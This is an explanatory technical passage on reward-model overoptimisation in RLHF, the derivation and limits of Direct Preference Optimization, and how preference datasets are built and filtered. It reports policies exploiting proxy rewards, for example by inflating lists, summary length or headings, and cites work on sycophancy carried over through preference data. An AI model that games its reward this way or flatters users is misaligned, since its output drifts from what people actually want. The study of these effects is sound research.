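Pretraining five networks takes far more compute than fine-tuning five copies of one, and the members of even the best ensembles still shared some errors. About 8% of both chosen and rejected responses in the helpfulness data contained lists, so labellers had shown no preference for them. After PPO against the separately pretrained ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, and summaries doubled in length. When the team optimised for factual accuracy instead, all the reward models gave higher scores to short summaries with fewer numbers, which leave less room for mistakes.

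Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved why averaging reward models reduces error only up to a point. Averaging divides the typical size of independent errors by the square root of the number of models, so averaging five leaves about 45% of it. Averaging does not reduce an error that all five share, such as a bias toward longer responses learned from the labels.

### Stopping early

Stopping near the peak requires nothing extra, and the best-of-*n* curve suggests that stopping a little early does little harm. In the worked example, *n* = 16 achieves 90% of the best gain with less than half the divergence. The peak is hard to recognise because the proxy score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall.

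A developer can have people compare checkpoints, or score the checkpoints with a second reward model not used in training. The second model needs to differ enough from the first to detect declines in quality that the first misses. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same labels and with a general language model that had never seen those labels. The general model detected more decline. Meta monitored Llama 2 with a second reward model trained on a wide range of public data. It also tested Llama 2 on held-out prompts to decide when to stop training, and had people evaluate the major versions.

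### Collecting labels on new responses

New comparisons between the current policy's responses correct the reward model on the kind of text the policy now produces. In 2023, Meta collected human judgements for Llama 2 in weekly batches, using responses from the latest model. It eventually had more than 1.4 million comparisons and trained five successive versions of the chat model. The scores from a second reward model never diverged from those of the main one. The team suspected that the repeated updates had helped, but did not train a version without them to check.

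*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the cycle of labelling, reward modelling and PPO four times, with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. Policies from the fourth round stayed above that level at similar distances. Training the reward model on the labels from every round worked better than using only the newest ones, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

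This roughly agrees with a prediction from Gao and colleagues' PPO curve. The curve implies that dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds gives an extra gain of *b*′*d* ln *k*, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round, and it cannot hold for very short rounds.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they started each round from the SFT model and trained it against the improved reward model. When they continued from the previous round's policy, that policy had often lost too much variety for better rewards to restore, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Developers can refresh the data for DPO in a similar way, though they have no reward model to update.

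Developers may need to keep collecting new labels. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chat system whose developers retrain their reward models with each new batch of preferences. On batches collected after training, the models predicted the preferred response only 55–60% of the time for fixed conversations and 50–55% for live ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

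## Training directly on the preference dataset

DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it, objected mainly to the complexity and instability of reinforcement learning. Fitting a separate reward model added a stage, but they did not object to learning a reward from comparisons. DPO still learns a reward, but it expresses that reward in terms of the policy, so fitting the reward to the labels also trains the policy.

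### The best policy for a given reward

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective for one prompt, with the KL penalty inside the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation with the same solution. Since *r*/β is the logarithm of e<sup>*r*/β</sup>, both terms fit into a single logarithm:

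$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. The denominator takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, so the results no longer add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum fixes that:

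$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \qquad\qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between *π* and *π*\*, minus ln *Z*(*x*). The policy does not affect *Z*(*x*), which depends only on the prompt, the reference model and the reward. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is *π*\*.

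We can check this with the wine question, where response A scored 1, response B scored 0, beta was 0.5 and the reference model gave each response a 50% chance. The reweighted values are 0.5 × e<sup>2</sup> = 3.69 for A and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for B, so *Z* is 4.19. The best policy gives A a probability of 3.69/4.19, or 88%, which matches the best row in the earlier table.

For a real model, nobody can compute *Z*(*x*). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible responses of exactly 100 tokens, and the sum covers every length. Even estimating it takes a lot of computation. Researchers knew the formula for *π*\* long before DPO, but they could not use it to calculate the best policy for a learned reward, so they used reinforcement learning to approximate that policy.

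### Cancelling the sum

Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The sum is still there, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

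$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

In the wine example, β ln(*π*\*/*π*<sub>ref</sub>) is 0.28 for A and −0.72 for B. Each is 0.72 less than the original reward, so the difference between them is still 1.

The last step puts this difference into the loss that developers use for reward models, with the policy in training, *π*<sub>θ</sub>, in place of the unknown *π*\*:

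$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Each term inside the brackets is an implicit reward. It is positive if the policy makes the response more likely than the reference model does, and negative if the policy makes it less likely. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset by ordinary gradient descent.

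The loss for each pair depends on only four numbers, the log-probabilities of both responses under both models. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Lambert gives the code for the loss in four lines in *Lecture 6*.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −35, which makes the rejected response about 148 times as likely. Training raises the chosen response by 2, to −38, and lowers the rejected one by 5, to −40. With beta at 0.1, the calculation is:

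- Implicit reward of the chosen response: 0.1 × 2 = 0.2
- Implicit reward of the rejected response: 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5
- Margin: 0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.7
- Predicted chance of the recorded choice: σ(0.7) = 67%
- Loss: −ln 0.67 = 0.40

Before training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so both implicit rewards were 0 and the loss was ln 2, or 0.69. The chosen response is now about seven times as likely as the rejected one.

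### Which pairs push hardest

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the policy's weights. Writing *r̂* for the implicit reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

The term in square brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ term scales this update. As in reward-model training, it equals the probability given to the wrong choice, so the pairs that the implicit rewards rank incorrectly get the most weight.

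| Margin (chosen minus rejected) | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −0.7 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A pair with a margin of −3 gets about 20 times as much weight in the gradient as one with a margin of 3, whether or not its label is correct.

A pair's weight depends on its margin, which is the difference in implicit reward between the two responses, and not on their relative probability. At the start of training, every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.50, even one whose rejected response is 148 times as likely as the chosen one.

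Beta determines how far the policy must move to produce a given margin. If labellers choose one response in a pair 70% of the time, the loss for that pair is lowest at a margin of 0.85. The gap between the two log-probabilities must then change by 8.5 with beta at 0.1, but only by 1.7 with beta at 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.5 for summaries and 0.1 by default elsewhere. Lambert notes that the best value depends on the model and the data.

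The weighting also keeps training under control. A simpler method, unlikelihood training, raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's without this weight. Because a log-probability can fall without limit, the method can keep improving its objective by making rejected responses ever less likely. When Rafailov and colleagues tried it on Reddit posts, the model's summaries repeated the word "when" dozens of times. The researchers left the method out of their summary and dialogue comparisons.

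### What DPO replaces and what it keeps

| Part of RLHF with PPO | In DPO |
|---|---|
| Preference labels | Still needed |
| Bradley–Terry model | Still assumed, with implicit rewards as the scores |
| Reference model | Still needed, now inside the loss |
| Beta | Still chosen by the developer |
| Separate reward model | Replaced by the log-ratio between policy and reference model |
| Sampling during training | Gone, since the responses are already in the dataset |
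| Value model | Gone |

DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so any constant added to both rewards cancels. It therefore needs neither *Z*(*x*) nor a value model. Rafailov and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged but can make the gradient estimates very noisy. PPO therefore trains a value model to estimate a baseline to subtract from the rewards, but this model can itself be hard to train. Other teams instead subtracted the score of a human-written answer, which amounts to estimating the baseline from a single sample.

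By the byte counts given for PPO, dropping two of its four networks cuts the memory needed for a 7-billion-parameter policy from about 252 gigabytes to 126, which holds the policy and its reference model. The reference model never changes, so developers can also compute its log-probabilities once, store them and remove the model from memory. Lambert says this halves peak memory compared with running both models together, but the saving may often be smaller, because the reference model takes up only 14 of the 126 gigabytes by the same byte counts.

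In DPO, the policy, rather than the dataset, takes over the reward model's job. Lambert notes that people often miss that DPO is, at its core, learning a reward model. The implicit reward can score even a response that nobody has labelled, such as the vinegar answer to the wine question, though DPO training never uses that score. Unlike DPO, PPO can train on prompts that have no labels at all.

DPO also changes the penalty on drifting from the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL constraint as entering DPO only implicitly, through the reference model's place in the loss. A developer using PPO can measure the divergence on fresh samples and adjust the penalty during the run, whereas one using DPO fixes beta in advance, and the loss measures movement only on the responses in the dataset.

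SLiC-HF, which came out slightly before DPO, also trains on chosen and rejected responses without reinforcement learning. Its loss pushes the chosen response's log-probability to exceed the rejected one's by a fixed margin, and includes an imitation term to keep the model writing good text. The loss has no reference model and is not derived from the RLHF objective. Lambert attributes DPO's larger following to both luck and effectiveness.

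### When both methods lead to the same policy

Rafailov and colleagues proved that replacing a free-standing reward model with a log-ratio doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can learn. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, since such a difference affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. They showed that every family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β ln(*π*/*π*<sub>ref</sub>).

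The proof starts by subtracting β ln *Z*(*x*) from any reward. This amount depends only on the prompt, so the new reward belongs to the same family, and the formula for the reward shows that it has the required form. If a second policy gave another member of the family, its probabilities would differ from the first policy's by a constant factor for each prompt. Both policies' probabilities add up to 1, so that factor must be 1 and the policies are the same.

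The theorem assumes that beta is above zero, that the reference model gives every response some probability, and that the policy can take any probability distribution over responses. Under these assumptions, DPO reaches the same policy as perfect RLHF if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons cover all the responses, and training finds the lowest possible loss. Real training does not fully meet these conditions.

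**Preferences may not fit any scores.** Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each preference implies a score gap of about 0.85. The gap between A and C is then about 1.69, so people should prefer A to C 84% of the time. If the real figure is 70%, no set of scores fits, even though everyone can agree on the order A, B, C. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that a larger model cannot remove the resulting error. A Bradley–Terry reward model has the same limitation, so this error is no reason to prefer RLHF.

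**A real policy cannot represent every possible distribution over responses.** Changing a network's weights to favour one response also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts by choosing each a third of the time. It has a single adjustable number, and raising it makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. Almost all the comparisons in the dataset are between the first response and the third.

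The labels correctly rank the first response above the third, so DPO raises the number, which makes the second response, the best of the three, less likely. With beta at 10 and no other comparisons, the three probabilities become 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower the number instead, as would DPO if most comparisons were between the first two responses. Unlimited clean labels do not help, because the problem is which pairs people compared and what the policy can represent.

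The example proves that this can happen, but not that it often happens in language models, which have billions of adjustable numbers. Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO, a modified loss that gives each training response an extra adjustable term. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. They did not include an RLHF policy in the comparison, so the result does not show how much of DPO's shortfall RLHF would have avoided.

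**The reward model has limits as well.** In Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, the outcome depends on which network is too limited, assuming unlimited data and perfect training:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can express the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
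| **Policy network cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

The reward model and the policy can differ greatly in size, as InstructGPT's did. Shi and colleagues found a case where RLHF does better than DPO with limited data, even when both networks are expressive enough. If only *k* of *d* features affect the reward, the error of a reward model designed to look for a few important features shrinks roughly as *k* ln *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons. DPO's error shrinks no faster than *d*/*n*. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, these rates are about 69/*n* and 1,000/*n*. The construction is deliberately simple, and a reward model trained in the ordinary way might not exploit the pattern as well.

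Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger objection in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that the equivalence holds only if the best RLHF policy gives each chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The DPO loss does not require this. Suppose the reference model had given the chosen response in the worked example a log-probability of −60 instead of −40. The same changes would produce the same loss of 0.40, but the rejected response would still be about 66 million times as likely as the chosen one.

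Both methods have this hazard. The reward formula holds whichever response is more probable, and if the true reward gap is 0.7, the best RLHF policy is exactly the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can also favour the rejected response. The example is better evidence for choosing a good reference model. When no suitable SFT model was available, Rafailov and colleagues made a reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Even with a good reference model, the loss constrains only relative changes, so both responses can become less likely.

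### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three kinds of text. In the most controlled test, GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The team generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs from each set. They then did 22 training runs with several methods and settings, measuring reward and KL divergence every 100 steps.

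DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier. That version had better information than DPO, so its lower reward must have come from the optimisation. This supports the complaint about reinforcement learning, at least for the PPO implementations and settings the team tried. But the classifier made no labelling mistakes, and short positive reviews are much simpler than an assistant's work.

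For summaries of Reddit posts, the team fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had published, and barely tuned beta. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, at which a model always picks its most likely next token. At higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, PPO's results could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's declined much less.

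In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. The 25 volunteers were mostly Stanford students, and two people judging the same pair agreed only 65% of the time. The margin of error would be about six points either way if the judgements were independent, but it is somewhat larger because most pairs received two judgements. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when also told to favour concision. The team used the second prompt for its main results because GPT-4's choices with it matched people's better overall.

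Both summarisers also summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones only 36% of the time, and PPO's only 26%. DPO kept its lead on this unfamiliar text even though PPO had trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts.

The evidence on dialogue is weaker because the team had no working PPO model to compare with. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A publicly available PPO model trained on the same data did no better than the untuned Pythia model with any prompt or temperature the team tried, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO matched or slightly beat it. Best-of-128 is a strong baseline, but it does not show how a well-trained PPO policy would have performed.

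GPT-4 judged the dialogues by comparing each answer with the response that the original crowdworker had chosen. When the question was "what is 7 plus 2", DPO's answer gave nine and then rambled about an invented method of arithmetic. GPT-4 preferred the crowdworker's chosen response, "11", as direct and accurate. The team published this mistake themselves, and a win rate over such responses is only a rough measure of quality.

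Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with no more than 6 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. According to Lambert, others didn't find data and settings that worked well, including surprisingly low learning rates, until the autumn of 2023. Developers then used DPO or its variants on much larger models, including Llama 3 Instruct and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4. The method works at that scale, although it has generally performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in later comparisons.

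## Choosing the response pairs for a fixed dataset

Developers who train a reward model can test it, find that it scores long answers too highly, and fix it before any policy learns from its scores. DPO skips that stage, so the policy learns from whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, even if nobody meant to reward it. Developers therefore have to decide what to reward while they build the dataset, when they choose the prompts, response writers, labellers and pairs. They also have to decide when to replace old pairs with new ones.

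### Where the public datasets came from

For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the prompts and chose between replies from the company's own models. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes how several later datasets were made. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, also rely on people. For HelpSteer2, annotators rated responses to 10,681 prompts on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

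UltraFeedback took more than 60,000 prompts from public collections, sampled responses from 17 language models, and used GPT-4 to score the responses for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. According to Lambert, these scores are usually turned into pairs by taking the highest-rated response as chosen and a random lower-rated one as rejected. GPT-4 sometimes gave both responses in a pair the same score, which made the choice between them arbitrary.

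The Tülu 3 preference mix was built in a similar way on a larger scale. Its developers combined prompts from more than seven sources, including UltraFeedback and WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong models such as a 70-billion-parameter Llama answered about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers. For each prompt, the best answer became the chosen response and a lower-scoring one became the rejected response.

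Developers can build some pairs without a judge. In maths, they can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. For precise instructions, Lambert suggests prompting a model for a poem about goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then prompting it again without that rule. The first poem is the chosen response and the second is the rejected one, and the prompt in the dataset must include the rule. Such pairs give a clear training signal about the rule, even if the rejected poem is otherwise better.

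### What AI judges save and distort

GPT-4o's labels for the Tülu 3 mix cost about $10,000, or less than four cents a prompt. A small contract for human labels costs about fifty times as much. The cheaper labels aren't obviously less accurate. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time, which is within the range of agreement among people in the early RLHF projects.

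When a single AI judge labels the whole dataset, its quirks recur throughout, while the quirks of many human labellers partly cancel out. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists research showing that length, formatting and resemblance to the judge's own writing sway AI judges.

It is harder to tell how much of a bias in the data comes from the judge. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, compares the lengths of chosen and rejected responses. The difference exceeded 538 tokens in a fifth of the pairs that a GPT model judged, and 564 tokens in a fifth of the pairs labelled by a simple rule, without any judge. Stronger models tend to write more, so a dataset can favour length even if nobody preferred the longer answer.

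Djuhera and colleagues also cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues, in which synthetic datasets gave better results than human-annotated ones, and separate scores for several qualities worked better than one overall score. The comparison was between whole datasets, so the prompts and response writers differed as well as the labellers.

### An audit of five datasets

To compare preference datasets fairly, Djuhera and colleagues trained the same two SFT models on each of five datasets with identical DPO settings. Two of these datasets have not come up before. The ORPO mix combines highly rated pairs from open sources and is named after ORPO, a method related to DPO. Code-Preference-Pairs matches working code with copies in which the dataset's creator inserted bugs. The scores below are averages over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths, instruction following and code.

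| Data for DPO | Size | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 prompts | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO mix | 44,218 pairs | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| Tülu 3 mix | 272,898 pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix (the team's own) | 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

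The Tülu 3 mix beat the other four existing datasets on both models, but it is also by far the largest. HelpSteer2 has about 4% as many prompts, so its low scores don't show that human ratings make worse training data than GPT-4's.

The team then used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label each prompt's topic, difficulty and quality, and the reward model FsfairX to score both responses. Requests for information were the largest category in the four general datasets, at 37% to 51% of prompts. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only a few per cent. More than three-quarters of the prompts were rated good or excellent in every dataset except HelpSteer2, where 35% were rated average or worse. Chosen responses generally scored higher when the prompt was better written.

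In the four general datasets, FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues treat the remaining pairs as potentially misordered. Some surely are, but careful people also disagree with each other on about the same share of pairs. FsfairX has a middling score on RewardBench 2, and it was trained partly on UltraFeedback, so it isn't a fully independent check on that dataset or on the Tülu 3 mix, which contains part of UltraFeedback.

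The team used these annotations to build UltraMix. They kept pairs with good prompts in which the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one, then removed duplicates, very easy prompts and the lowest-scoring chosen responses. On Llama, the remaining 170,000 pairs averaged 54.2, barely above the Tülu 3 mix's 54.0, and did worse on code and instruction following because the filters had removed too many useful examples of those skills. Adding 17,000 maths and code pairs raised the average to 55.4, and another 3,000 pairs about information seeking and reasoning, with slightly weaker prompts, raised it to 56.0.

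The final mix is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 mix and beat it on all eight models the team tried, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The size of the lead is less certain than its consistency, because the team revised the recipe after seeing benchmark results and then reported final scores on the same benchmarks. A gain of 0.7 points is also large for 3,000 pairs, which make up less than 2% of the data.

A reward model did much of the filtering here, although DPO was meant to work without one. The team also tested two ways of using a reward model to filter HelpSteer3-Preference. Keeping only the pairs that FsfairX ranked in the same order as the dataset raised the Llama model's average from 51.5 to 52.3, while keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest score gaps lowered it to 50.5. A large gap evidently doesn't guarantee a useful pair, though part of the drop may be because the second filter discards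 more data.

### Hard pairs and near-ties

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend almost the opposite filter. They use a DPO-trained model to compute the gap between the implicit rewards of the two responses in each pair, then keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They argue that these pairs are the hardest and so produce the largest updates.

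One weakness in this argument is that DPO weights each pair by the training policy's own gap, which starts at zero for every pair, while the selection uses the gap from a different, finished model. The selection also ranks gaps by their signed value, so a gap of −3 counts as smaller than one of 0.1, and the first pairs selected are those whose labels the finished model's scores most strongly contradict. If those scores contradicted the labels as often as FsfairX's did, the selected 10% would consist entirely of pairs that Djuhera and colleagues would discard.

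The selection nevertheless did well in DPO. Qi and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on four datasets and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses with a GPT judge. These are the rates after a correction for length:

| Dataset | All pairs | Hardest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 17.9% | 16.6% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% |
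| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 18.4% | 17.5% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 19.9% | 18.6% |

Models trained on a random tenth of the data scored within about a point of those trained on the full set or beat them, so most of these pairs add little to performance on this kind of test. Choosing the pairs carefully adds roughly another point.

Training on only the selected pairs may weaken other abilities. When the team trained reward models on the same selections, the models trained on the full set scored higher overall on three of the four datasets. On Skywork's data, accuracy on reasoning pairs was 83.5% with the full set and 61.4% with the hardest tenth, a loss that wouldn't show up on a chat benchmark.

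Some pairs are hard because neither response is better. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Meta's Llama 3 team discarded pairs with similar responses before DPO. They tested whether that is wise. For Chinese-to-English translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic measure. They paired the best with the worst to form a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores to form a near-tie, labelling the marginally better one as chosen. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each type. They ran similar tests on French translation and on summaries.

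Adding near-ties to plain DPO lowered the best quality it could reach on all three tasks. It also kept the policy closer to the reference model. If people pick each response half the time, the ideal margin between implicit rewards is ln(0.5/0.5), or zero, so the policy should keep the two responses' relative probability the same as in the reference model. Plain DPO has no label for a tie, so it treats one response as the winner and pushes the policy towards a preference that people don't have.

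Replacing the Bradley–Terry model with one that allows ties solves the problem. A version from 1967, by Rao and Kupper, adds a threshold α to the margin *d* between two responses:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d - \alpha)$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Chen and colleagues set α to ln 3, so two equal responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. With a margin of 2, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4%, and they tie 25%. Training on a tie pulls the margin towards zero.

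With this loss, near-ties no longer hurt performance. The policies did about as well as those trained with plain DPO on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the reference model. They were also better at recognising ties, whereas the plain DPO policies strongly favoured one response in most evenly matched pairs. Dropping ties is therefore sensible with the ordinary loss, but it discards information that a modified loss can use.

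### Learning from two weak models

The usual recipes put a lot of resources into getting good chosen responses, but Geng and colleagues asked whether this is necessary. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a pair can improve a model even when neither response is better than what the model already writes, as long as one is reliably better than the other.

Their simplest experiment rewarded bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model used an average of 5.9 headings per response. Supervised training on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, since the model imitated them. DPO on pairs where a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1, and pairing responses with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. The model had learned the direction of the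 difference between the paired responses and gone far beyond the number of headings in either.

The results for general quality were similar, on a much smaller scale. The team removed every UltraFeedback response from a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. DPO on the remaining pairs raised Llama 3.1 8B's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5. Supervised training on the chosen responses alone lowered it to 56.1.

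In the main test, the team rebuilt the Tülu 3 mix using the same prompts. A small model wrote every chosen response, and an even smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response. No judge evaluated the responses. The team then ran DPO on the Tülu 3 SFT model, which has 8 billion parameters and averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Policy after DPO |
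|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 mix | – | 63.0 |

The best low-compute dataset matched the original and took about 6% of the computation to generate. Always preferring the larger model's response gave the same label as GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs. Relabelling the data with GPT-4o lowered the average slightly, to 62.9.

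The "weak" models are weak on average, but not at every skill. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, double the student's 31.2, so some of the improvement in maths may have come from a stronger teacher. Llama 3.2 3B provides clearer evidence because it was marginally worse than the student at grade-school maths problems, yet its pairs raised the student's accuracy from 76.0% to 81.5%.

The team also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from one to five. Results improved as the gap in quality grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the student's own, improving them further added little. Two datasets that paired the 72-billion-parameter model with another strong one made the student worse, because DPO was lowering the probability of responses better than the student could write.

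### Why the difference can be enough

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each input is a random point in a space of many dimensions, and a true direction θ* determines whether the right answer is yes or no. A model is also a direction, and its accuracy depends on its angle to θ*. An angle of 36° gives 80% accuracy, 54° gives 70% and 72° gives 60%. Training makes the better teacher's answers more likely and the worse teacher's less likely. On average, each step moves the student in the direction

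$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where *θ<sub>c</sub>* is the better teacher and *θ<sub>r</sub>* the worse one. The better teacher points more nearly towards the truth, so the difference always has a component in the true direction, however poor both teachers are. Their errors also affect the step. But in a space with many dimensions, those errors are nearly at right angles to the student's, and seldom make them worse. With more than 2,000 dimensions, a student at 80% accuracy improves with at least 90% of possible teacher pairs at 70% and 60%.

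The improvement guaranteed by the theorem may be small. If the two teachers' errors are unrelated, the student in this example can reach only about 80.2%, and training for too long would eventually reduce that to 57%. If both teachers err in the same direction, the subtraction cancels most of the error and the student can reach about 87%. That would favour pairing two models from one family, as the team did, although a language model is much more complicated than this classifier.

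### What else separates two models

The larger model in a pair differs from the smaller one in more than quality. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out what the labels imply when one model writes every chosen response and another every rejected one. The reward that fits them best is the logarithm of how much likelier the first model is to write a response than the second:

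$$r(x,y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives the reference model's probabilities multiplied by (*p<sub>C</sub>*/*p<sub>R</sub>*)<sup>1/β</sup>. Suppose the two models differ only in how often they use lists, with the larger one using them in 60% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. The odds of a list are then 3.5 times as high for the larger model. With β at 0.1, the best policy's odds of a list would be 3.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 276,000, times the reference model's. Training stops long before that, but the formula shows how a preference for three headings over two could lead a model to write 81 headings.

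Curci and colleagues measured how much such habits reveal about the label. If the chosen model shows a feature with probability *p<sub>c</sub>* and the rejected model with probability *p<sub>r</sub>*, someone who looked only at that feature could guess the label with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

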